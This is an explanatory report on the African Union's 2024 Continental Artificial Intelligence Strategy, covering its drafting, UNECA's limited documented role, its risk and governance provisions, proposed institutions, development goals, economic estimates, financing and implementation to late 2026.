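# UNECA and the African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2024

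## How was the strategy written, and what did UNECA contribute?

The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the African Union's plan for how its 55 member states should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI) between 2025 and 2030. The union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra, Ghana, at a session on 18–19 July 2024. The strategy is just over sixty pages long and covers the use of AI in farming, health care, schools and public services. It also covers the skills and computing power that most African countries lack, and the harm that AI could do to their people.

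The African Union is an intergovernmental organisation based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Heads of state and government take the most important decisions in its Assembly. Ministers from the member states sit on the Executive Council, which answers to the Assembly. The African Union Commission is the secretariat, which prepares texts and carries out the decisions of the other two bodies. The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA, though it calls itself ECA) is a regional commission of the UN. It is also based in Addis Ababa but has no authority over the African Union. It convenes ministers, publishes studies, trains officials and gives governments technical help. In 2024 its training institute ran 34 activities for 4,892 people from 46 countries, according to the United Nations' *Summary of the work of the Economic Commission for Africa, 2024–2025* (2025).

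### What adoption means for member states

The Council's adoption of the strategy does not bind any government to pass an AI law, set up a regulator or spend money. The strategy is not a treaty, so states have nothing to ratify. The African Union does have a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, which dates from 2014 and came into force only in June 2023. The Council made only requests of member states, according to the summary in *Strategy as Governance* by the legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo (2025). It asked them to support the strategy's implementation, to have their diplomats at the UN argue for the companion African Digital Compact, and to promote the strategy in international talks on AI.

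Much of that is diplomacy, which fits how the AU Commission presented the document. UN members were then negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the AU Commission, told the Council that the strategy and the African Digital Compact would "serve as advocacy instruments" for a common African position in those negotiations. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the strategy is hardly an instrument of AI governance. They contrast it with the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy, which was followed by a binding AI Act in 2024, and find no comparable route to a treaty or a law in the African text.

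The drafters gave member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for "domesticating" the strategy. Domesticating a treaty normally means passing a law to give it effect, but the drafters used the word more loosely, mainly to mean that each government should write and carry out a national AI strategy in line with the continental one. Governments have no obligation to do this, but those that want to can start from an agreed text.

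### The drafting, 2019–2024

In 2019, the African Union's standing committee of ministers responsible for communication and information technology met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked for a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African stance on AI, a framework for building capacity across the continent, and a think tank that would recommend projects for countries to work on together.

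In the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024), the ministers ask the Commission to set up the group, but in the final version they ask the member states. The final version is right, since Yilma and Wodajo quote the ministers' declaration as addressing the member states. Yet the Commission wrote in April 2024 that it had established a working group of member states and pan-African organisations. Either it had taken over the earlier group or it had convened a new one.

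The working group first met in February 2021, with Egypt as chair. Its stated mission was to produce a single African strategy. Little more became public for over a year.

Meanwhile, another part of the African Union, its development agency AUDA-NEPAD, had begun writing a draft with a group of scientists called the High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies. They held writing workshops from May 2022, starting in Dakar, Senegal, and gathered their experts in Kigali, Rwanda, from 27 February to 3 March 2023 to finish the draft. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023), member states were then to review the draft, and heads of state were to launch it at their summit in January 2024.

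That did not happen, and AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future* announced another meeting to finalise the draft, in Addis Ababa on 7–11 August, probably in 2023. By February 2024 AUDA-NEPAD had given the document a more modest title, calling it a roadmap "contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI", and the cover was still marked "Draft 1.0". The agency released the roadmap in February 2025, seven months after the Council had adopted the Commission's text, and described it as a complement to that text.

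Yilma and Wodajo could not tell whether AUDA-NEPAD's drafting was part of the process that began in Sharm El Sheikh. The names of the people involved suggest that it was largely separate. In the February 2024 draft of the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD lists the panel, its secretariat and 27 researchers. In the adopted strategy, the Commission lists about 45 contributors, three of them from AUDA-NEPAD. Nobody is on both lists. The strategy's account of its origins also omits the workshops, going directly from 2019 to November 2023.

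In that month the ministers' committee met in Addis Ababa and approved a conceptual framework, which defined the main elements of a future strategy. The Executive Council endorsed it at a session dated 14–15 February 2024 in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024), and told the Commission to speed up work on the full text. In March, drafters of the strategy and officers of the Commission took part in a dialogue with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that has its own AI principles. One reported benefit for the drafters was information about practice elsewhere. Yilma and Wodajo take the dialogue as a sign that the strategy owes more to Western models than its drafters admit.

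The Commission then held a brief public consultation, which it announced in the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024). It held four online sessions between 19 and 24 April, on the opportunities of AI, its risks, the capabilities that Africa needs, and cooperation. Each was to have half an hour of panel discussion and an hour for audience questions and comments. Anyone could also send written comments by 25 April. A full draft was ready in May, so the drafters had at most five weeks to incorporate the comments.

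More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024 and unanimously endorsed the strategy. The African Union Commission's press release, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), describes this step as adoption, but the ministers' committee then sent the text to the Executive Council, which adopted it five weeks later. The web page for the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated 9 August, uses "endorsed" instead. The difference in wording does not seem to matter.

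Yilma and Wodajo call the process rushed and opaque. The dates support the claim that it was rushed. The conceptual framework had settled the outline by November 2023, but most of the text seems to have been written in a few months of 2024, with the UN summit in September as the deadline. The charge of opacity is only partly fair, because the consultations were open to everyone and the May draft circulated outside the Commission. But who proposed which passage is still not public, and that is the main difficulty in working out what UNECA did.

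### UNECA's part in the text

UNECA took part as one member of a large task force. No public document links any particular passage of the strategy to it.

The task force gave the Commission "guidance and support" during the drafting. The task force's experts came from the Commission's departments, AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's specialised institutions, the working group on AI, Africa's regional economic communities and other African organisations. The strategy also lists two UN bodies as members, UNESCO (the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization) and UNECA. The May draft already listed them in the same words.

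In the acknowledgments, the Commission credits Mactar Seck and Dereje Ashenafi of UNECA, among others, with "substantive contributions and inputs". The programme of UNECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026) lists Seck as chief of the section for frontier technologies, innovation and digital transformation.

It is hard to tell how much work the credit reflects, because the list of contributors is broad. It also includes staff of the African Union's police cooperation body and of the Union's mission in Brussels, as well as the Commission's senior communication officer, who was a press contact for the June announcement. Some of these people may have written whole pages, while others may have commented once on a draft.

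UNESCO is the only outside organisation that the Commission thanks for "technical support", in a separate sentence after the list of names. In the May draft, the Commission also credited UNESCO with financial support, but it left this out of the final version without giving a reason. At least five UNESCO staff are on the list of contributors, compared with two from UNECA.

The difference is even larger in the body of the text. The table shows where the African Union's strategy draws on each organisation's work.

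| Part of the strategy | UNESCO's work | UNECA's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of AI in Africa | A 2022 forum for southern Africa; a 2021 survey of needs in 32 countries; two assessment methods | A research centre in the Republic of Congo |
| Governance | Ethics guidelines; a method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems | None |
| Education | Guidance for policy-makers and on generative AI | None |
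| Skills | A training programme for the judiciary; a handbook for teachers of journalism | None |
| Media and information literacy | A policy brief; an online course; help with a regional framework | None |

None of the footnotes cites a UNECA publication. The imbalance also grew during drafting. The summary of the May draft lists fourteen action areas, and the adopted text adds a fifteenth, information integrity and media literacy. The May draft already had a section on this subject, but making it an action area gave more prominence to a topic for which the drafters rely heavily on UNESCO.

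Citations do not prove authorship, and any competent drafter in 2024 would have used UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states had adopted unanimously. The handbook for journalism teachers is stronger evidence, because it is an unusual source for a continental AI strategy and suggests that somebody close to the drafting knew UNESCO's catalogue well. The only comparable sign of UNECA's involvement is the short item on the Congolese centre, which UNECA helped to establish in 2022. If UNECA staff supplied any wording, it was most likely there, but this is a guess.

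UNECA claims a part in the strategy on its web page *Africa Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, where one entry is headed "AI Continental Strategy in Collaboration with African Union Commission". Below the heading, UNECA reports that the Council endorsed the strategy and says that it supports the development of "key continental frameworks" together with the Commission. It gives three examples, which do not include the AI strategy: a digital transformation strategy, a framework for a single digital market, and the Global Digital Compact.

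UNECA also describes the strategy on its web page as a plan for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but the strategy covers AI in general. This would be an odd mistake for a co-author, although whoever wrote the page may not have been involved in the drafting. Elsewhere on the page, UNECA is quite specific about what it did. For Ethiopia's digital identity programme, for instance, it says it recruited consultants and helped obtain a software licence for checking biometric data.

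UNECA's public statements from the drafting period add little information about its contribution. On 3 March 2024, less than three weeks after the Council had told the Commission to hurry, a panel discussed AI policy at UNECA's conference of finance ministers in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe. UNECA's Executive Secretary, Claver Gatete, spoke about internet connections and energy supply. UNECA's release on the event, *Africa needs effective policies and infrastructure to prosper from artificial intelligence* (2024), does not mention a continental strategy. The Commission's notice of the April consultations and its press release on the June meeting do not mention UNECA. At the Council session in July, Faki Mahamat greeted UNECA's Executive Secretary near the start of his address (*Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*, 2024), but this was protocol and is not evidence that UNECA helped draft the strategy.

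UNECA could also have influenced the strategy indirectly. In July 2023 it brought representatives of 32 member states to Cape Town for the first African consultation on the Global Digital Compact, which covered AI regulation among other subjects. A year later the Commission wanted the AI strategy for the same negotiations. Ideas from Cape Town may well have reached the drafters through officials who took part in both, though there is no record of this. Influence through AUDA-NEPAD's drafting is less likely. UNECA has signed an agreement with the agency on a joint work programme for 2024–2028, but none of its staff are among the people AUDA-NEPAD lists as authors and researchers of the roadmap.

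UNECA's report to the UN for 2024–2025 is probably the best evidence of how much it contributed to the strategy, since an organisation has every reason to list its achievements there. The technology section covers robotics training for 889 students in Ethiopia and Tanzania, smart farming in Botswana, draft digital strategies for the Gambia, cybersecurity training in Congo, and Ethiopia's identity programme, but not the continental AI strategy. Timing cannot explain the omission, because the energy section includes a continental framework to attract private investment in energy, which African heads of state adopted in February 2024, five months before the AI strategy. UNECA describes that framework as "developed in collaboration with ECA". If UNECA had written a substantial part of the AI strategy, the report would probably include a similar line.

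## What does the strategy say about risks, ethics and governance?

The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy lists risks in about a page and sorts them into four groups. It does not rank them, estimate how likely they are or cite any source for them.

The strategy puts environmental risks first. AI uses a lot of electricity, which adds to carbon emissions, and discarded equipment becomes electronic waste. Data centres also need fresh water for cooling, which threatens regions that are already short of it.

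The system-level risks are bias and loss of privacy. Training data usually come from rich countries, so a system may work badly for Africans or discriminate against them. The strategy's main privacy concerns are for children, who are already victims of cybercrime, and for women and girls, whom scammers target.

Structural risks affect whole economies and societies. Automation may put people out of work and widen income gaps. People without internet access or digital skills may fall further behind, and women may lose more than men because they start at a disadvantage. Generative AI also threatens the intellectual property of people whose work it uses.

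The fourth group, risks to African values, includes disinformation, hate speech, election manipulation and unlawful surveillance. It also includes foreign influence, since AI built outside Africa may weaken national sovereignty, civil liberties and pan-African values. The last risk is that AI systems appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge.

The strategy also says that Africa is "less vulnerable to AI misuse" because it has digitised little of its heritage so far. That is true of copying, since nobody can take traditional knowledge from the internet if it is not there, but a model that has seen little of this knowledge is more likely to get it wrong. The strategy's plan to digitise African languages would reduce the danger of misrepresentation but make appropriation more likely.

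The strategy's groups of risks overlap, with privacy in one and surveillance in another, but this matters little because no later part of the text depends on the grouping. The strategy also acknowledges that the effects of AI on employment in Africa are poorly understood, and calls for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks.

### Safety and human control

The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy says AI systems in Africa should be "safe and secure". It defines this to mean that unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into them, that no data breaches occur, and that operators quickly find and contain any breach that does. This definition covers only information security, so an AI system could meet it in full and still give patients dangerous advice.

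The strategy also lists risks well beyond its own definition, including misuse such as disinformation, illegal surveillance and online violence against women. It draws on a British government paper for a list of threats from generative AI, including fraud, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse images and fake media that erode trust in government. Physical dangers arise once generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems.

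The strategy's passage on military AI has the clearest example of harm without an attacker. If a system wrongly predicts a conflict with a neighbouring state, it can start what the strategy calls a feedback loop, in which the government raises its alert level, the neighbour sees this and raises its own, and each increase gives the other side a reason for another.

The strategy's list of risks and its section on safety do not include loss of human control, meaning that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. Human control over AI appears once in the strategy, in a summary of Resolution 473 within a survey of earlier African initiatives. In that 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI and wanted this requirement to become a human rights principle. The strategy's own recommendations do not include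 the requirement.

Existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or never recovers from a catastrophe, also appears once. The strategy asks the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but does not suggest what position Africa should take. Such a position would be useful at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the UN has since created, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. A UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026) described the meeting's central question as whether AI can benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm".

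The AU Peace and Security Council (2026), the union's body for preventing and managing conflicts, has gone further than the strategy on human control. In April 2026 it called for AI rules in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". That phrase is common in debates about autonomous weapons, so the Council was probably thinking more of weapons than of AI in general.

### Ethical principles and UNESCO's methods

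The strategy has eight guiding principles:

- local first
- people-centred AI
- human rights and human dignity
- peace and prosperity
- inclusion and diversity
- ethics and transparency
- cooperation and integration
- skills, public awareness and education

Several of these principles are development goals more than limits on what AI may do. "Local first" means that AI should address African problems with African talent, and nearly the same sentence appears under "people-centred". The most precise principle is inclusion and diversity, which rules out discrimination on many grounds, including sex, ethnic origin, disability, language and political opinion. "Ethics and transparency" is much vaguer. It lists outcomes to avoid, such as bias and loss of culture, but not who must disclose what to whom.

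The strategy also draws on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which it describes as having ten principles. AI should be transparent, inclusive, sustainable and useful to society. It should not discriminate or cause harm, and it should respect people's privacy and autonomy. The other two principles are responsibility and accountability. Most of the ten reappear among the strategy's own eight principles or in its recommendations, though human autonomy is not one of the eight. The strategy also calls for separate ethics guidelines adapted to Africa.

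UNESCO has two assessment methods that governments can use to apply its Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology shows how well prepared a country is to develop and use AI ethically. The Ethical Impact Assessment is for single projects. Before using an algorithm to decide who receives welfare payments, for example, a ministry could use the assessment to work out whom the system might harm.

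The strategy describes the Ethical Impact Assessment as best practice and suggests consulting the communities that a system would affect. The method's obvious weakness is that it helps project teams assess their own systems. The strategy stresses independent review in the same passage but does not specify who would check a team's answers. The job might fall to the independent oversight institutions that it calls for in each country, which would enforce standards and offer redress to people whose rights a system had violated.

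### Five steps to governing AI

The strategy sets out five activities for governments. The first is to enforce existing laws and amend them where necessary, since data protection, consumer protection, competition, cybersecurity and intellectual property laws all apply to AI to some extent. The second is to look for gaps in the law. The strategy's examples are protection for gig workers, standards for AI that public bodies buy, and approval of AI as a medical device.

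The third step is a national AI strategy, written after open public consultation. Fourth, governments should introduce tools for assessing AI systems, such as UNESCO's, and bodies that can review them independently. The fifth step is continuous research into new risks and whether the rules work. It includes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products for a limited time or in a limited area under close supervision.

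Starting with existing law is sensible because it can apply to AI before a parliament passes any law on the subject. Yilma and Wodajo describe research by Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczynska on Worldcoin, a foreign company that collected biometric data in Kenya for a digital identity system. The researchers found that the company had breached Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act several times, so existing law did cover the case. They also found problems with enforcement, particularly over the deletion of data.

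The strategy is less helpful on new laws. It recommends "risk-based" regulation, in which stricter rules apply to more dangerous uses, but does not say which uses are dangerous or which a government should ban. It cites the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a British AI regulation as best practice. Yilma and Wodajo point out that Canada never enacted its bill and that Britain had not formally introduced a regulation, so only the EU's AI Act was a law.

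In 2025 Yilma and Wodajo knew of only two African countries with AI bills, Morocco and Ethiopia. Ethiopia's draft would prohibit certain systems, create criminal penalties, and give regulatory powers to the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute. Because the institute develops and markets its own AI products, giving it these powers fits badly with the strategy's call for independent oversight.

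### The proposed bodies and their state in late 2026

The drafters also propose several new institutions and tools. The table gives the main ones.

| Proposal | Task | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regional ethics board | Review plans for new large-scale AI systems | Unclear; still a proposal in 2025 |
| Advisory board | Give the African Union and its members research and technical help | Unclear; still a proposal in 2025 |
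| Expert group on peace and security | Assess how AI affects peace and security | At work since March 2025 |
| Yearly conference on AI safety and security | Share experience and train officials | Related meetings, but no clear match |
| Public registers | List AI systems in use, the people affected, incidents and ways to complain | Unclear |

The expert group is the only one that clearly exists, as the Advisory Group on AI, Governance, Peace and Security. The Peace and Security Council asked for it on 13 June 2024, the day the ministers finished their meeting on the strategy. It is not clear that this was the same plan, but Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council closely, treats the two as one in *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025). The group first met on 6 March 2025. It has nine members, according to TheCable's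 *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*, and Itodo, a Nigerian civil society leader with a four-year term, now chairs it.

In June 2024 the AU Peace and Security Council asked the AU Commission for a comprehensive study of AI's effects on peace, democracy and development. By April 2026 neither the study nor a common African position on the subject was finished, and the Council asked the Commission to hurry. AI governance was on the agenda when the Council met its European Union counterpart in November 2026, allAfrica (2026) reported.

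The advisory group is separate from the advisory board, which would deal with AI governance in general. The drafters planned to create the board in 2025 or 2026, but Yilma and Wodajo still described both bodies as proposals in 2025. The Council's communiqué of April 2026 mentions several AI institutions, including a fund and a network of national centres, but neither of these bodies. That makes it less likely that they existed by then, though a council concerned with peace and security might have had no reason to mention them. The strategy also provides for a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. In April 2026 the Council told the Commission only to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI, with a remit wider than safety and security.

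Three meetings come close to the yearly safety conference. The African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025) describes the first, a policy dialogue on developing and regulating AI held in Addis Ababa in May 2025. The second was an AI for Africa Conference in Cape Town that September. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the African Union's Assembly decided in February 2026 to make it annual, though not specifically as a safety conference. The third was a conference on cybersecurity and AI in Addis Ababa in June 2026, the first of its kind, which UNECA's *Cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026) reports. It may be the closest in subject, since the strategy defines safety largely as information security.

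### Testing the ethics board

The ethics board is the most ambitious of the proposals because it would assess AI systems before anyone built them. Under the strategy, the board would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a potentially significant impact on African societies.

A university laboratory in Nairobi, for example, might want to train a large language model for East African languages. It seems to be the kind of applicant intended, but the strategy does not define "large-scale" or say whether the laboratory would have to apply or what would happen if the board refused. Because the strategy is not binding, an application could become compulsory only if governments passed laws requiring it or funders made approval a condition of their grants. The second route is easier, and the regional fund for responsible AI that the strategy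 also proposes could set such a condition.

A more typical project would adapt a model from abroad to Swahili or Hausa. It is unclear whether this counts as developing a novel system.

Read literally, the proposal also covers a company in California that is training a general-purpose chatbot which millions of Africans will use, but that company would have no reason to apply. The board could not stop the training, inspect the model or demand test results. The same would be true of most large systems, since Africa has only about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Amani Africa.

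The board could still review the chatbot after its release and publish an opinion. The opinion would carry some weight if governments used it when deciding what to buy, and the drafters want standards for public purchases of AI. European rules affect companies abroad because access to the European market is valuable, as Spiniello notes in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (2026). If all 55 member states bought AI under the same standards, they might have some similar influence, but a small country on its own would have very little. A free app would be harder still to influence because no ministry has to buy it. For such an app, governments would have to rely on data protection and consumer law, as Kenya did with Worldcoin.

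As proposed, the board would therefore mostly examine African developers, while foreign products would reach the public without review. That would be an odd result for a strategy whose first principle is "local first". It would make more sense for the board to review both African and foreign systems before public bodies start using them.

### Criticism and the case for present harms

Some critics doubt that the strategy is as African as its drafters intended. Yilma and Wodajo argue that Western models influenced much of the text and that it does not draw properly on African systems of ethics and knowledge. They therefore expect member states to copy European law, as those states did with data protection. The treatment of Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of shared humanity, supports this criticism. The drafters describe it in one clause, as a value that puts the community above the individual,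 and do not explain in any recommendation what it would change in an AI system.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, is more favourable. It praises the "local first" principle for moving control over the design and regulation of AI to Africa. Nanjala Nyabola, whose work Yilma and Wodajo summarise, criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu but thinks the strategy's ethical demands at least point in the right direction. The strategy's aims do seem to be African, but the tools for achieving them come largely from elsewhere, including UNESCO's assessment methods and the British list of threats.

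CIPIT argues that the drafters did not pay enough attention to the most vulnerable users of AI, such as people with disabilities and people in rural areas. It also warns that the African Union has produced too many overlapping documents on AI. That problem remained two years later, when *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) warned of fragmented policy across the union's institutions. The paper also urged the Peace and Security Council to look more closely at autonomous weapons, data centres' use of water and energy, job losses and biometric surveillance. The strategy had already named nearly all of these as risks in 2024, so naming them seems to have had little effect on the Council's work.

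Other researchers think that Africa is doing too little about AI safety. Only Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa show meaningful activity, according to the University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, and no African country has an AI safety institute. The paper proposes an African institute, tests of AI systems in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly safety forum at African Union level. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) supports a similar programme. The proposed forum closely resembles the conference that the strategy had proposed a year earlier, which suggests that plans for the conference had made little progress.

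These researchers do not want governments to turn from present harms to distant ones. Their plan begins with the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects, which is close to the strategy's emphasis. Putting present harms first makes sense because disinformation and biased systems are already hurting people, and because African governments have some power over how companies use AI in their countries but almost none over how foreign laboratories train their models. The work would also help with later dangers, because a country that records incidents and employs people who can test AI systems is better prepared for any kind of failure.

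But a failure in a system built elsewhere could still do great damage in Africa, and African states' lack of influence over that system would not protect them. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) argues that African states are more exposed to harm from AI and that global governance alone will not be enough to protect them. On this view, the strategy leaves too much to global debates. It could have recommended that governments plan for the failure of foreign systems on which their hospitals or power grids depend, without taking a position on human extinction.

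In June 2024, while the strategy was under discussion, Nthati Moorosi of Lesotho, who chaired the bureau of the ministers' committee, spoke about the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. According to the African Union's press release, Moorosi said that when the world addresses this problem, "the unique needs and contexts of Africa" must be part of the discussion. The adopted text does not take up this demand for a say in whose goals AI systems will pursue. The phrase "AI alignment" does appear in it, but as the title of a table that matches uses of AI to the goals of Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan.

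## What does the strategy want AI to do for development, and is it being carried out?

Most of the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a development plan tied to Agenda 2063. The drafters set fifteen objectives for 2030, with an action area for each. In the main text of the African Union's strategy, the action areas fall under six focus areas:

| Focus area | Action areas |
| --- | --- |
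| Governance | Laws, policies and oversight bodies |
| Benefits | Public services; priority sectors; private companies; start-ups |
| Capabilities | Data and computing; information integrity and media literacy; skills; research |
| Risks | Ethical principles; safety and security standards |
| Investment | Public and private money |
| Cooperation | Work among African states; global AI governance; partnerships outside Africa |

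The foreword and the summary list only five focus areas because they include governance under dealing with risks, but the action areas are the same.

The areas depend on one another. Suppose a start-up in Ghana wants to build an app that recognises crop diseases from photographs. It needs pictures of local plants, computers to train a model and people who know how to train it, all of which the strategy calls capabilities. It also needs investors, clear rules on data and farmers with smartphones. If the app works, a neighbouring country may want to adopt it, which is easier if the two countries have similar rules.

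### Agriculture, health, education and climate

The strategy puts agriculture, health and education first. Most African economies depend heavily on farming, and both Agenda 2063 and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals stress health and education. Climate change comes next. In 2022, weather, climate and water hazards directly affected more than 110 million Africans and caused over $8.5 billion in damage.

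In agriculture, small AI projects already diagnose plant diseases, predict prices and advise farmers. The strategy proposes a centre of excellence to study these projects and spread what works. For health, it calls for AI tools that address the particular problems of African countries, such as infectious diseases and the health of mothers and children. In education, it recommends that governments check AI systems before schools use them. For climate change, its main proposal is early-warning systems that use AI to predict floods, droughts and storms.

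The proposal for schools is the easiest to act on, because a ministry could start by testing the products it is about to buy. Much of the rest is vague. In all four sectors the strategy recommends centres of excellence that collect examples, and in most of them it also recommends efforts to "raise awareness". This is understandable, as the African Union does not run hospitals or schools, but collecting examples will not give a rural clinic a working diagnostic tool.

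The strategy's advice on public services is more practical. It recommends that governments begin with small experiments, and it calls for a regional database of what public bodies have tried. For private companies, it suggests choosing AI applications that suit a country's existing industries, such as image recognition for food processing.

### Electricity, data and other gaps

These plans can't progress far without capabilities that most African countries lack. Power cuts are common, and many users rely mainly on generators for electricity. The share of Africans using the internet rose from 20% in 2015 to 40% in 2023, but high prices, a lack of skills and a shortage of appealing content still keep people offline.

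Developers also need data on African conditions and languages. Most public bodies and companies do not share theirs, often because they have no good system for collecting and managing it. A few companies hold most of the data about Africans.

In 2023 Africa had just under a hundred large data centres, 1.8% of the world's total. The continent's data centres met only about a tenth of demand. Researchers could use computers abroad, but slow connections and unsettled questions of data sovereignty make this difficult.

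Skills will probably take longest to develop. The strategy calls for basic coding and logic in primary schools, AI in secondary schools, advanced research at universities, and special courses for school dropouts and unemployed graduates. Training people will not be enough, because other countries also want to hire them. Africa has just 3% of the world's AI talent, according to an African Union press release from May 2025, and the union's infrastructure commissioner, Lerato Mataboge, warned that emigration was reducing it further.

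The strategy's proposals do not match this diagnosis. It calls electricity and broadband essential, but has no action area for either. The action area on data and computing covers data centres, but its actions are mainly data policies, shared pools of data, research and forums to encourage investment. None of them commits anyone to build a data centre. The strategy may leave electricity to the African Union's energy programmes, which include the investment framework of February 2024. It is harder to justify leaving computing power to others, because it is central to an AI strategy.

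### Checking the economic estimates

The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy acknowledges that there is little evidence on AI's economic effects in Africa. It instead uses global estimates from two consulting firms, McKinsey and PwC.

The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy attributes to McKinsey an estimate that generative AI could add $2.2–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. If Africa gained 5% of this, according to the strategy, its GDP would rise by $110–220 billion a year. McKinsey's range actually starts at $2.6 trillion, which would raise the lower figure to $130 billion. The bigger problem is that the strategy gives no source for its assumption of 5%. By the strategy's own figures, Africa produces roughly 3% of world output and has an even smaller share of the computing power, so 5% seems optimistic.

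The estimate that the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy attributes to PwC cannot be right. It says AI could contribute $1.5 trillion in Africa, and equates this with 6% of African GDP. But the Strategy elsewhere puts the combined GDP of African countries at about $3.4 trillion, so 6% would be about $200 billion, and $1.5 trillion would be 44%.

The strategy cites PwC's 2017 report *Sizing the Prize*, which has no separate estimate for Africa. PwC groups the continent with Oceania and the smaller Asian markets, and expects AI to add $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, to the whole group by 2030. The strategy's 6% figure probably comes from there. Its $1.5 trillion figure is close to a tenth of PwC's global estimate of $15.7 trillion, and another passage raises the possibility of Africa capturing "just 10% of the global AI market". The strategy seems to combine a tenth of the world total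 with a percentage for a different group of countries.

The drafters then conclude that the marginal return on investment in AI is high. Even if the $1.5 trillion is right, this does not follow, because the return also depends on costs, which they do not give. A finance minister would do better to ignore the figure. The text has other slips, which fit the rushed drafting. The drafters put Africa's share of the world's population at 15% in one place and 18% in another, and they expect its free-trade area to boost output by $29 trillion by the year "20250".

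### Who should pay?

The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy calls for African governments and companies to provide most of the money for AI on the continent. This is meant to protect sovereignty, since a country that depends on foreign money for its AI may lose control over it. But the strategy also calls for outside partners to support data, computing power, skills and research, the things a country most needs to control its own AI.

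The two positions are compatible if outside money helps to build capabilities that Africans then own and pay to run. For instance, a donor could buy computers for a university, and the university could decide who uses them, but it would soon need the donor again if it could not pay for electricity and eventual replacements. The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy does not say who should own what or how to split the costs. It calls for outside support to fit Agenda 2063, but that plan is so broad that almost any project would fit it.

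Foreign money already plays a large part in African AI. The drafters' examples of AI programmes in Africa include a responsible AI observatory with Canadian and Swedish funding and a German training and advice programme. The drafters call private African financing "insignificant". African AI start-ups attract little funding, and it is unevenly spread. Mataboge said Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of it in the first quarter of 2025.

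AI also has to compete for funding with everything else that governments need to pay for. UNECA's *Report on United Nations support for the African Union* (2026) puts the financing gap for the current ten-year plan under Agenda 2063 at $3.3 trillion, almost as much as the continent produces in a year. In February 2026 the African Union launched a strategy for raising more money within Africa to fill this gap. The strategy could help AI indirectly, but the money would also be needed for many other things.

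The strategy's main financial proposal is a regional fund for responsible AI, with money from development funds, companies and philanthropists. AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap of February 2025 proposes an AU AI Investment Fund, which would be part of an existing African fund for education, science and technology and would draw on national technology budgets and sovereign wealth funds, among other sources. These may be the same fund, but AUDA-NEPAD does not make this clear. Its plan comes closer to having Africans pay, although it also recommends tax breaks to attract foreign investors.

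### The timetable and the missing plan

The strategy has two phases. In the first, from 2025 to 2026, the African Union and its members would set up governance frameworks, write national AI strategies, seek funding and train staff. A review would follow in 2027. The second phase, for "core projects", would run from 2028 to 2030.

Preparing before spending large sums makes sense, but the schedule is slow for a technology whose "unprecedented speed" the strategy mentions in its introduction. The core projects would start almost four years after adoption and have three years at most to show results. AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap moves faster, with pilot projects in farming, education and health care in 2025–2027 and an expansion of AI in public services in 2028–2030.

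The strategy has no budget and few deadlines, and it rarely names who is responsible for an action. The drafters do promise two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030. They asked the AU Commission to provide the details in a five-year implementation plan. The contents page of the *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (May 2024) listed sections called "Implementation Plan" and "Summary of Actions and Outcomes". Neither heading is in the adopted text, so the drafters seem to have postponed this work.

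It is uncertain whether the Commission has since written the plan. In April 2025 its new chair, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, spoke at an AI summit in Kigali. *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025), a report by Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA, said the African Union was already helping member states "through its five-year implementation plan". That suggests the plan is finished, but it does not seem to be public, and the phrase may refer only to the strategy's five-year timetable. Without a published plan, outsiders cannot tell whether the African Union is on schedule.

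### Progress by late 2026

With the first phase almost over, the African Union can point to meetings, some training and one expert group, on peace and security. There is much less evidence of money or infrastructure.

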